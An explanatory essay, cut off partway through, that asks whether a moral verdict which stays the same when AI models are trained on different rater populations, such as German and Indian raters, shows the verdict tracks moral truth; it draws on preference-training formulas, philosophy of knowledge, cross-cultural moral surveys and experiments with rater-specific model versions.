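# Do AI moral verdicts that hold across rater populations and cultures track moral truth?

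## What is the test, and what must it tell apart?

Companies train AI language models partly by having human raters compare a model's answers, then training the model to give the preferred kind more often. Many of these answers involve moral judgments. A model trained this way may learn what is right, or only what its raters approve of. It is hard to tell which from the model's answers, because decent raters approve of many right answers. One proposed test is to change the raters and see whether the model's moral verdicts change too.

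Suppose a company trains two copies of one model, one on ratings from people in Germany and the other on ratings from people in India, and keeps everything else the same. It then asks both copies whether a grown daughter with a spare room may refuse to house her ageing father, a question neither saw in training. If the German copy answers that she may and the Indian copy that she may not, each has probably picked up the outlook of its raters. If both give the same answer, they may have grasped the right answer, but the agreement could also have other, quite different causes.

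People disagree about such duties. *Family policy from a global perspective* records that the World Values Survey, which is repeated in many countries, has people rate the statement "Adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents" on a five-point scale. In the German interviews of 2017–18 that the World Values Survey (2023) released, 730 of 1,528 people agreed (48%) and 553 disagreed (36%). These are raw counts of interviews, not population estimates. For India, the Pew Research Center's *How Indians View Gender Roles in Families and Society* reports on a different question, which children should be responsible. Sons and daughters together was the answer of 58% of adults, while 39% said mainly sons and 2% mainly daughters. These answers don't show how many Indians would deny the duty altogether. Indian law is consistent with custom, though. The Parliament of India's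 *Maintenance and Welfare of Parents and Senior Citizens Act, 2007* (2007) includes a place to live in "maintenance", along with food, clothing and medical treatment.

The example has two complications. First, a single country can yield different rater pools (the groups of people whose judgments go into training or testing a model). In the Pew data, 60% of people in Karnataka say that sons should have the main responsibility for ageing parents, against 25% in neighbouring Kerala, so the result depends heavily on where in India the company recruits. Second, the two sets of raters may have different fathers in mind. *Living arrangements and property ownership among families in India* points out that older people in India depend largely on their families, often by living with them, whereas some other countries have well-developed welfare systems. A German rater who pictures a father with a pension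 and an Indian rater who pictures one with nowhere else to go could share every moral principle and still disagree about the daughter, so a fair version of the question has to specify the father's circumstances.

### How ratings shape a model

Training starts with a base model. Engineers train it on a very large body of text to do one thing, predict what comes next, and along the way it absorbs much of what people have written about parents and duty. It will continue a sermon as readily as an advice column. To turn it into an assistant, the developer has it write several candidate responses to the same prompt and shows them to raters, who pick the one they prefer or give each a score. In one common method a second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each response a number *r*, and training fits these numbers so that the probability of a rater preferring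 response A to response B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores mean that raters should split evenly, and a lead of 1 for A means that they should choose it about 73% of the time. The developer then adjusts the language model so that responses with a high *r* become more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Other methods skip the reward model and train on the raters' choices directly. This whole later stage is called post-training.

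The number *r* predicts how much raters will approve of A, and nothing in the formula refers to whether A is correct. If Indian raters prefer the response that tells the daughter to make room, its *r* goes up whether or not she ought to, and if German raters prefer the opposite response, that response's *r* goes up instead. A model rewarded for approval might therefore learn only its raters' opinions. But if raters judge thousands of easier cases well, a model could learn the considerations behind those judgments (need, past promises, the burden on the carer) and in principle apply them to a new case better than the raters do, though training on approval doesn't guarantee this.

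Agreement with a single pool of raters cannot show whether a model has moral insight or has learned that pool's opinions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi, a model built to deliver moral judgments, learned from 1.75 million human judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Many people found its responses to dilemmas intuitive, which would happen whether the model had real moral insight or had learned what educated Americans tend to think. Most evaluations have the same limitation. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that 52 scored the models against some reference standard, such as the judgments of crowd workers or experts. A high score on such a test shows that the model agrees with the people who supplied the standard.

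Educated Americans are also unrepresentative of people in general. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the label WEIRD for people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, who supply most of the evidence in psychology. It cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialised countries, home to 12% of the world's population. Its own review, which included research on fairness and moral reasoning, found that WEIRD people were often outliers. So an obvious worry about a model like Delphi is that its verdicts reflect only WEIRD people's moral views, and the obvious response is to try other raters.

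### Invariance and tracking

A verdict is invariant if it stays the same when the rater pool changes. Anyone with a copy of the model trained on each pool can check this. Whether the verdict tracks moral truth depends on why the model gives it, which no one can tell from the answer alone.

The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1981 proposed an account of knowledge with two counterfactual conditions. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical explanations*, these are that if *p* were not true, the person would not believe it, and if *p* were true, the person would believe it. The conditions exclude beliefs that are true by luck. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* retells Bertrand Russell's example of someone who looks at a clock at noon and sees that it reads noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve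 hours earlier. The person's belief about the time is true, but if they had looked ten minutes later, they would have formed the same belief and it would have been false.

For a language model, we can replace "believes" with "gives the verdict", which leaves open whether models have beliefs. A model tracks the truth on a question if it gives its verdict because the verdict is correct, so that it would have answered differently if the correct answer had been different. Suppose the daughter is in fact morally permitted to refuse, and the German copy gives that verdict. If it would have given the same verdict even if she were not permitted to, because its raters like that answer, then it is right only by coincidence, like the stopped clock.

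Moral realists hold that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. Many add that the basic moral truths are necessary, in the way that seven could not have failed to be prime. Nozick's test cannot be applied to such truths, because there is no possible situation in which they are false, and he admitted that his condition does not extend to necessary truths. *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle* follows the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane in reading the counterfactual more loosely, so that people can intelligibly imagine the moral truths being different even if they could not have been. The test is then well defined, but nobody can carry it out as an experiment.

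Duncan Pritchard offers a more usable repair. He defends a related condition, safety, on which a known belief could not easily have been false. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard handles necessary truths by holding the method of forming beliefs fixed and considering whether it could easily have led to a false belief about some *other* proposition. For the model, this means keeping the training the same and varying the question. The new question might add that the father beat his daughter throughout her childhood, or that he has a good pension and would rather live near his friends. Even if moral principles never change, the right answer about a particular father depends on the facts, and a model that tracks moral truth should change its verdict when the right answer changes. But someone has to know which changes of fact matter and in which direction, and on a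 hard question that is what people dispute.

Other philosophers think that moral truth is what people would endorse if they knew the relevant facts and thought the matter through. For them the counterfactual is straightforward: if informed reflection had come out the other way, the model's verdict would have too. Ratings are also closer to the truth on this view, since reflection has to start from judgments roughly like them, although a crowd worker choosing between two responses has hardly completed it. But informed reflection might reach different conclusions in Germany and in India, in which case there might be no single correct verdict for both. Copies of the model that each tracked the truth for their own population would then have to disagree, and agreement between them would be a sign that at least one was wrong.

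So the test assumes that the question given to the two copies has one right answer. But Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, and that outside extreme cases evaluators should check whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range instead of looking for a ground truth. If the father's case is one of these problems, the two copies could disagree without either being wrong.

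### Four explanations and their predictions

Suppose there is a right answer, and both copies say that the daughter may not refuse. The copies may give this verdict because it is correct (tracking). Each copy may be giving the verdict its own raters would approve (mirroring). German and Indian raters may share some source of moral error and have passed the error on to both copies (shared human bias). Or the agreement may come from something the copies have in common whoever rates them, such as the base model, its training text or the candidate responses (shared source).

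| Explanation | Where the pools agree | Where the pools disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Same verdict, which departs from the pools' view if both pools are wrong | Same verdict, so at least one copy contradicts its own raters |
| Mirroring | Same verdict, the one both pools hold | Different verdicts, each copy siding with its own pool |
| Shared human bias | Same verdict, including any error the pools share | Both copies lean the same wrong way, and give the same verdict if the lean outweighs the difference between the pools |
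| Shared source | Same verdict, whatever the raters think | Same verdict, close to what the base model or the candidate responses already favoured |

When the rater pools agree on an item, every explanation predicts that the copies will agree too. If both copies condemn a son who steals his mother's savings, that doesn't show which explanation is true. The useful items are contested ones, on which the pools give different answers. If each copy mirrors its own pool, the copies must disagree on these items, so agreement between them is direct evidence against mirroring. The strength of that evidence depends on how probable each explanation was beforehand.

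Tracking, shared human bias and a shared source all remain possible explanations. Shared bias could produce agreement even on a question that divides the raters. Suppose people everywhere give the claims of relatives more weight than they deserve, but German raters make an exception for elderly parents. A copy trained on hundreds of German judgments about siblings, cousins and children could learn the general habit and miss the exception. Changing the raters can reveal some biases, but only those that vary between pools. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal, and Henrich and colleagues describe research from the 1960s which found that people in some societies are more susceptible to it than people in others. A distortion like this can show up as a difference between pools, but one that affected everyone equally would not, however many countries took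 part. Although Henrich and colleagues emphasize variation, they expected people in all societies to share basic aspects of thinking and motivation, probably to a substantial degree.

The two copies' verdicts can have a shared source even without a common human psychology. Both copies start from the same base model, and the penalty for drifting from it keeps them close to it. If every candidate response urges the daughter to talk to her father and look for a compromise, no rater in either country can reward anything else. The copies may even be mirroring a third population, the people who wrote the training text.

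A split between the copies is easier to interpret, because at least one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong. The other may be right, but only because of where the company happened to recruit its raters, since the same procedure produced the wrong verdict with different raters.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Much of the evidence on culture and AI morality comes from comparisons that do not change the rater pool. The easiest is to ask one model the same question in several languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that models' moral judgments differ systematically between languages, and that translation errors do not explain the differences. Models generally did best in English, even when the researchers scored each language against the majority judgments of its own speakers. So a prompt in Hindi does not reliably elicit Indian opinion, and it may not even elicit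 competent reasoning. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study in which two older models, ChatGPT and Llama2Chat, did no better than chance in Hindi on a standard test of moral reasoning.

Telling a model to answer as a particular sort of person has a different defect. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which such personas shifted models' moral decisions substantially more than the same traits shift real people's, especially for political personas. A model playing an Indian grandmother may exaggerate what Indian grandmothers think. Changing the language or the persona also changes only the prompt, so every answer comes from a model with the same training from the same raters.

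Comparing models from different countries doesn't isolate the effect of their raters. MINT Lab reports a study by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which English-trained models expressed individualistic moral beliefs and Chinese-trained models put family and social cohesion first. The raters could have caused that difference, but so could the training text, the developers' rules or the candidate responses, all of which can differ between companies. Agreement between models is no easier to explain. All the models in the study displayed gender bias, which few people would consider moral insight, and the comparison cannot show whether they got it from people in general or from overlapping training text.

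The only way to vary the raters alone is to train copies of the same base model on ratings from different pools, as *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) did with feedback from groups such as women and men. The developer also has to hold fixed the prompts, the candidate responses, the number of ratings and the training method, and make sure that a translated question still means the same thing to both pools. If the candidate responses differ, the copies will differ in the text they are trained on as well as in who rated it. But identical responses are also a shared source, which can make the copies agree for reasons unrelated to the raters or the truth.

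## Where do human populations agree and disagree about morality?

Only contested questions can provide evidence against mirroring, so anyone running the test needs to know in advance which moral questions divide people, which groups they divide, and how deeply. Psychologists, anthropologists and survey researchers have collected much evidence on this, mostly for other purposes.

### What the questionnaires measure

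Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS) read out a list of actions and ask whether each can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". Respondents answer on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The list includes cheating on taxes, accepting a bribe, homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and a man beating his wife. Average answers on bribery are towards the "never" end in nearly every country. Average answers on homosexuality are close to "never" in Egypt and Jordan but well into the upper half of the scale in Sweden and the Netherlands.

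A country's average answer doesn't show how much its people disagree, though. If half the respondents answer 1 and half answer 10, they disagree sharply and the average is 5.5. The average is also 5.5 if half answer 5 and half answer 6, but then they largely agree that it depends. A company choosing rater pools needs to see the whole spread of answers.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel also used WVS data for their cultural map, which places countries along two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People score as traditional if they say that God is very important in their lives, that children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination, that abortion is never justifiable, that they are very proud of their nation, and that they want more respect for authority. The other axis runs from survival to self-expression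 values. People score towards survival if they put economic and physical security ahead of free speech and having a say, describe themselves as not very happy, would not sign a petition, think homosexuality is never justifiable, and think you have to be very careful about trusting people.

To compute the axes, researchers run a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding sets of answers that tend to go together. It yields a weight *w* for each of the ten measures on each axis, and a person's score on an axis is roughly

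score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₀z₁₀,

where each *z* is the person's answer to one question, rescaled so that the average respondent gets 0. The five measures listed for an axis carry most of the weight on it. A country's position on the map is the average for its people.

Only two of the ten measures, those on abortion and homosexuality, record people's verdicts on an action. The measures of happiness, trust and petition signing don't cover moral questions. Two countries can lie far apart on the map partly because people in one are happier and more trusting. A company that picked its rater pools by their distance on the map might therefore get less moral disagreement than it expected.

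Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the MFQ-2, a questionnaire designed specifically for morality, to replace an older version that worked poorly outside the West (*Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, 2023). It has 36 statements, six for each of six areas of moral concern. One of the purity statements is "I believe chastity is an important virtue." People rate each statement from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"), and their score for an area is the average of its six ratings. The main study had 3,902 participants in 19 countries, about 200 in each. A survey company recruited them to match each country's population on traits such as age and gender.

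| Area | What it covers | Lowest country average | Highest country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
| Proportionality | Reward in proportion to merit or contribution | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
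| Authority | Deference to legitimate authority and tradition | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

The older version had a single area for fairness. Atari and colleagues split it into equality and reward for merit because people who favour one don't reliably favour or oppose the other. Across the 19 countries, the average correlation between the two was 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. Raters who all say they want a fair answer may therefore want quite different answers.

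In all 19 countries, the averages for care and proportionality are above 3, the middle of the scale. Averages for the other four areas are above 3 in some countries and below it in others. The gap between the highest and lowest country is widest for loyalty, but the averages are most spread out overall for purity. The researchers advise comparing the purity averages cautiously, because people in different countries seem to respond to some of the statements differently.

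Based on the published averages and standard deviations, differences between countries account for about 31% of the variation in how much people value purity (0.29 out of 0.95) and about 10% for equality (0.10 out of 0.98). The rest is variation among people in the same country. Each percentage is the variance of the 19 country averages divided by the sum of that variance and the typical variance within a country.

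Religion and politics account for some of the variation within countries. Muslims in the study averaged 3.94 on purity, Christians 3.21 and people with no religion 2.45, a gap nearly as wide as the one between Egypt and Ireland. Part of this gap reflects differences between countries, since most of the Muslims lived in a few of them. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* cautions against treating each country as one culture, and notes that conservatives rate loyalty, authority and purity substantially higher than progressives do.

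### Crashing cars and runaway trolleys

Someone can score high on both care and authority without having decided which matters more. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, used an online game to make people choose. In each round, a self-driving car is about to crash, and the player decides whether it swerves and kills one group or stays on course and kills another. Over a session of 13 crashes, the game varied nine things, including the number of people in each group, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were human or pets, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Players in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

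For each feature, the researchers calculated how much it changed a character's chance of survival, averaging over everything else in the scene. Being young instead of old raised that chance by 49 percentage points. The preferences for young people, for larger groups and for humans over animals were the strongest worldwide. Among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves, no preference reversed direction when players were divided by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion.

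Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three large clusters by repeatedly merging those whose nine preferences were most similar. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Southern players also had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger preference for women and for fit people.

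The researchers standardised the preferences before comparing the clusters, so a low score in one cluster means only that the preference is weaker there than elsewhere. Eastern players could still prefer to save the young. If three copies of a model each mirrored a different cluster, all three might say the car should spare the child, and they would differ only in how many old people it took to change that verdict. A test that recorded only whether each copy spared the child would show invariance even though each copy was mirroring its own cluster.

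Some differences between countries may also reflect circumstances more than principles. Players from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more lenient towards jaywalkers. The researchers suggest this is presumably because those players are used to people breaking rules and getting away with it. A country's cultural distance from the United States, based on WVS data, had a correlation of 0.49 with the difference between its players' choices and Americans'. That correlation is substantial, but countries with similar WVS responses could still often disagree about crashes.

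The same website offered three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway railway car is about to kill five people. In Switch, a bystander can divert the car to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, and only the body of the person on it would stop the car. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the car's path. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 in every country. On average, 81% would sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

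Willingness to sacrifice one person varied a great deal. Americans were among the most willing of the Western participants, and Chinese and Japanese participants were among the least willing of the Eastern ones. Willingness was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.67 for the three versions of the dilemma. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to endorse the sacrifice where friends are hard to replace because a reputation for coldness does more harm there. Other research has found that people trust someone less if they endorse the sacrifice. If this explanation is right, some raters may be giving the socially safe answer, and a model trained on their ratings would learn it as readily as a considered judgment.

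The participants were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were younger than 32 and 73% had been to college. Young, educated men who share links to online experiments may be more alike across countries than the general population is, so part of the agreement could come from who took part. Outside this group, *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of the sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua.

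In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the bystander uses physical force and uses the victim's death as a means of saving the others. *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) separated these two factors with a wider set of trolley and speedboat stories, given to 27,502 people in 45 countries. People in all three of the study's country clusters (Eastern, Southern and Western) judged the sacrifice less acceptable if it took physical force. On a nine-point scale, the difference in the trolley stories was 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West.

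The researchers also expected force to matter more when the death was a means than when it was a side effect. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't, and counted anything above 10 as strong. For the trolley stories, the factor was about 150 billion in the West, 9.4 in the South and 0.6 in the East. The Eastern figure is too close to 1 to count for or against the effect, so it doesn't show that Eastern participants reason differently. These results exclude people who already knew such dilemmas or failed attention checks, as the researchers had planned, which removed 80.6% of participants. When those who knew the dilemmas were included, the evidence became overwhelming in the South too but stayed weak in the East (2.9).

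The most robust agreement in these experiments is about comparisons. People in very different places agree that pushing is worse than diverting, but disagree about whether either is acceptable. We therefore couldn't tell which country's raters had trained a model from its verdict on the comparison, though we might be able to from its verdict on whether pushing is acceptable.

### Shared rules, different requirements

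Anthropologists' records cover many societies that online experiments don't reach. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used these records to test a theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours (and injuries), being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The researchers searched ethnographies of 60 societies, which an earlier project had chosen to represent the world's regions, and collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Coders marked whether each paragraph presented any of the seven as good or bad.

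Curry and colleagues found 962 moral judgments of these behaviours, and 961 were positive. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. One ethnographer wrote that stealing openly can be admirable among them because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone, but seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. Curry and colleagues' supplement also lists an earlier study of India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia that found general consensus on the seriousness of antisocial offences.

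This is strong evidence that no society in the sample treats any of the seven as simply bad, but weaker evidence that all societies hold all seven rules. The average society's paragraphs contained positive evidence for 4.4 of them and didn't mention the rest. The coding was also generous, counting even a passing mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval.

Each of the seven rules is also very broad, which matters more for the choice of test questions. Under "family", the coders' instructions list caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death, passing on property to one's children and favouring one's family. A society that demands blood revenge and one that demands nursing care would both count as approving of help for the family. The rule also doesn't settle the case of the daughter and her ageing father, especially if her children, who are family too, need the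 spare room.

The rules also conflict with one another. Apart from the Chuuk case, Curry and colleagues found 18 examples in the records, nine of them between helping one's family and helping one's group. Their theory predicts that people will condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. But people can accept this theory and still disagree about how much a son owes his village when his mother is ill.

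People who share a moral rule can also apply it differently because they hold different beliefs about the world. Atari and colleagues recall a finding from the 1980s by the anthropologist Richard Shweder and others that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to cut his hair or eat meat in the ten days after his father's death, acts that violated practices connected with "death pollution". A Western son who has a haircut during that time means no disrespect, and his neighbours see none. Both sons may think that one should honour a dead father, so their societies would agree if asked about that principle but disagree if asked about the haircut.

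Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people across cultures share perhaps the most obvious principle of blame, that it is worse to do harm on purpose than by accident. They told short stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. In the stories someone hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. In some versions the act was deliberate or there was a motive for it, and in others it was an accident or there was a reason not to do it.

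Across all the societies, intention or motive made the odds of a judgment one step harsher about five times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for taking the bag, but only 1.5 times as high for the food taboo. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba of Namibia. With about 30 people per society, the study could have missed a modest effect, but was unlikely to miss one as large as in Los Angeles. Anthropologists have reported norms on Yasawa against speculating about why other people act as they do, which could explain the result there.

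Yet people on Yasawa, like participants in the other societies, judged hitting someone much less harshly if the hitter was fighting off an attacker or needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. None of the ten societies judged an attacker more leniently for sincerely believing that hitting weak people is good because it toughens them up. Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere consider the reasons for an act to some extent, but that societies differ in which reasons count and for which offences. As with the family, people agree on the general rule but disagree about what it covers.

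### Sorting questions for the test

A question counts as agreed if most people in every rater pool give the same answer, and as contested between countries if the usual answer differs from country to country. Other questions divide people within a single country. The table sorts nine examples.

| How far people agree | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed wherever researchers have looked | Is it good to help one's family? | Yes in every society for which Curry and colleagues found evidence |
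| | Is hitting an attacker less bad than hitting someone unprovoked? | Yes in all ten societies that Barrett and colleagues studied |
| | Is diverting the trolley more acceptable than pushing someone in front of it? | Yes in all 42 countries in the study by Awad and colleagues |
| Contested between countries | Is homosexuality justifiable? | WVS averages near "never" in Egypt and Jordan, in the upper half of the scale in Sweden and the Netherlands |
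| | How much does purity, including chastity, matter? | Average of 4.19 out of 5 in Egypt and 2.51 in Ireland (Atari and colleagues) |
| | Is taking someone's bag by mistake much less bad than stealing it? | Clearly so in Los Angeles, little or no difference among the Hadza of Tanzania, the Himba and on Yasawa (Barrett and colleagues) |
| Contested within countries | Must adult children provide long-term care for their parents? | In the WVS interviews in Germany, 48% agreed and 36% disagreed |
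| | Would the world be better if everyone earned the same? | About nine-tenths of the variation in equality scores is within countries (calculated from Atari and colleagues) |
| | May one push a person off a bridge to save five? | Country average of 51% in favour (Awad and colleagues), with large differences between countries as well |

The three questions that divide countries are the natural ones for comparing two copies trained in different places. Questions that divide people within each country can mislead if the company changes only the country. Suppose that raters choose between a response that endorses pushing and one that rejects it, in the same proportions as the trolley participants. By the formula for reward models, a split of 81 to 19 gives the popular response a lead of about 1.45, while a split of 51 to 49 gives it a lead of only 0.04. A split that even hardly moves the model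 either way, so both copies will probably keep whatever verdict the base model favoured. Their agreement would look like independence from the raters, even though the raters had no clear opinion for them to follow.

The company can avoid this by dividing its raters into the groups that disagree on a given issue. These might be progressives and conservatives for equal incomes, and devout and nonreligious people for chastity. If all the raters came from the same country, both groups could read every question in the same language, so translation couldn't explain any difference in their answers.

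## Do models trained on different people's feedback give different moral verdicts?

Versions of a model trained on different people's feedback usually differ slightly, often shifting toward the views of the people who trained them. But most of the experiments measured things related to morality, such as rudeness or general opinions, rather than moral verdicts. The experiment that came closest to testing this question did ask moral questions, but it compared each version's answers only with those of people from its own country, not with the other versions' answers.

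### Women and men, liberals and conservatives

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five exchanges about gender between a user and a chatbot. The chatbot's responses came from a model without safety filters. It was sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone empathetic or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the responses ranged from kind to abusive. Participants rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total.

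All participants rated exchanges from the same set of 1,761, translated for those in Germany, but groups of raters judged them differently. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a response a higher toxicity rating. On emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any of the five scales, and the researchers did not train separate versions for the two countries.

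They did train separate versions for women and men, for liberals and conservatives, and for White and Black raters, with an equal number of ratings in each pair. Their method was direct preference optimization (DPO), one of those that skip the reward model. The developer starts with pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that raters scored higher (*y*⁺) and one that they scored lower (*y*⁻), and keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. For any response *y*, let

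s(y) = log(probability of y under the model in training) − log(probability of y under the frozen copy).

This number is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. The developer then adjusts the model to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(s(y⁺) − s(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the same curve as in the formula for reward models, with *s* in place of *r*. Before training, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so both values of *s* are 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, the difference in *s* becomes log 4, or about 1.39, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The pair's weight in the training update is proportional to 1 − σ, which drops from 0.5 to 0.2.

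Raters who disagree push the model in opposite directions, so an evenly split group hardly changes it, as with a reward model. Raters in the study disagreed a good deal even within their own groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

Ali and colleagues repeated the training with seven small models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score each version's responses. Its scores agreed with those of two human experts about 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses. The three differences below are averages over the seven models, and all are statistically significant.

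| Versions compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness (0 or 1 for each response) | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness (0 or 1 for each response) | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity (from 0 to 1) | −0.035 |

The first two differences mean that about five more responses in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. The third difference, between the women's and men's versions, is only about a seventh of the 0.242 drop in toxicity that came from training on everyone's toxicity ratings. So these versions probably learned mostly the same things about toxicity, as we would expect if women and men agree about the worst responses.

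Women were more likely than men to call a response toxic, and the versions trained on women's ratings were less toxic. The models may be mirroring their raters, but harsher marks alone would not produce this difference. DPO uses only which of two responses scored higher, so if women had ranked the responses as men did but given harsher marks, both groups would have supplied the same pairs. Either the groups ranked some responses differently, or the difference arose from which exchanges each group happened to read. All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their consistency doesn't show that a new sample of raters would have the same effect. The sample included only 138 Black participants, who gave about 690 ratings for emotional awareness.

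Nobody asked these versions whether an act was right or wrong. A model could become politer without changing any of its moral verdicts, and a polite response can defend a terrible act. Both countries in the study are also WEIRD, as Ali and colleagues point out.

### A panel drawn by lot

Another way to change the raters is to choose different people from one large dataset. In one such dataset, PRISM, people from many countries chatted with AI models and scored several candidate responses at each turn. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* to ask whether a more representative pool of raters would produce a more representative model. Sortition means choosing people by lot, subject to quotas, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do.

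They trained four versions of the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B, with DPO. The first was trained on feedback from all 1,394 raters, and the second on feedback from 230 people PRISM's makers chose to represent the United States. The third used a panel of 145 raters drawn by lot to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. The fourth used all the raters but weighted each by their chance of being on such a panel. Every version received the same number of training updates. The panel supplied only 5,737 of the 57,750 pairs, so its version was trained on each pair about twenty times, compared with twice for the full-pool version.

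To compare the versions, the researchers took 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the versions' answers. The panel's version beat the full pool's 61.8% of the time and the American sample's 57.6% of the time. Weighting the raters had less effect, and the weighted version beat the full pool's 52.0% of the time.

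A model trained on people who resemble Americans thus came closer to principles that Americans had chosen, as mirroring predicts. But only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The panel resembled Americans much more in age and religion than in nationality. The choice of raters was also not the only difference in training, because each panel member counted equally, whereas people in the full pool had more influence if they scored more responses. Fit with 75 general principles is also quite different from a verdict on a contested moral question, and the researchers did not compare a Western panel with a non-Western one.

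### Versions for five countries

Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026) came closest to the test in *PALMs*. They trained five versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each on choices that people in one country made between candidate responses. The countries were the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy. The choices came from the Community Alignment dataset and ranged from 92,348 pairs for France to 192,696 for India. The researchers translated everything into English so that language would not differ between versions.

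Each version first learned to imitate the responses that its country's raters preferred, and then went through DPO. A different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote explanations of why a person of the rater's age, gender, education and politics might prefer one response, drawing on theories of personality, national culture, values, morality and beliefs about the world. The five versions trained on these explanations and wrote their own before answering. Some of what they learned about Indians may therefore come from Qwen's associations rather than from the raters.

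The researchers tested the versions on personality, cultural norms, general values and morality. For morality, they used 23 questions from the World Values Survey that they had not used in training. They described various residents of a country to the model, collected its answers, and scored how closely the distribution of those answers matched that of the country's real respondents, with 1 being a perfect match. The last column of the table shows the results for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a commercial model that received the same descriptions but was not trained on any one country.

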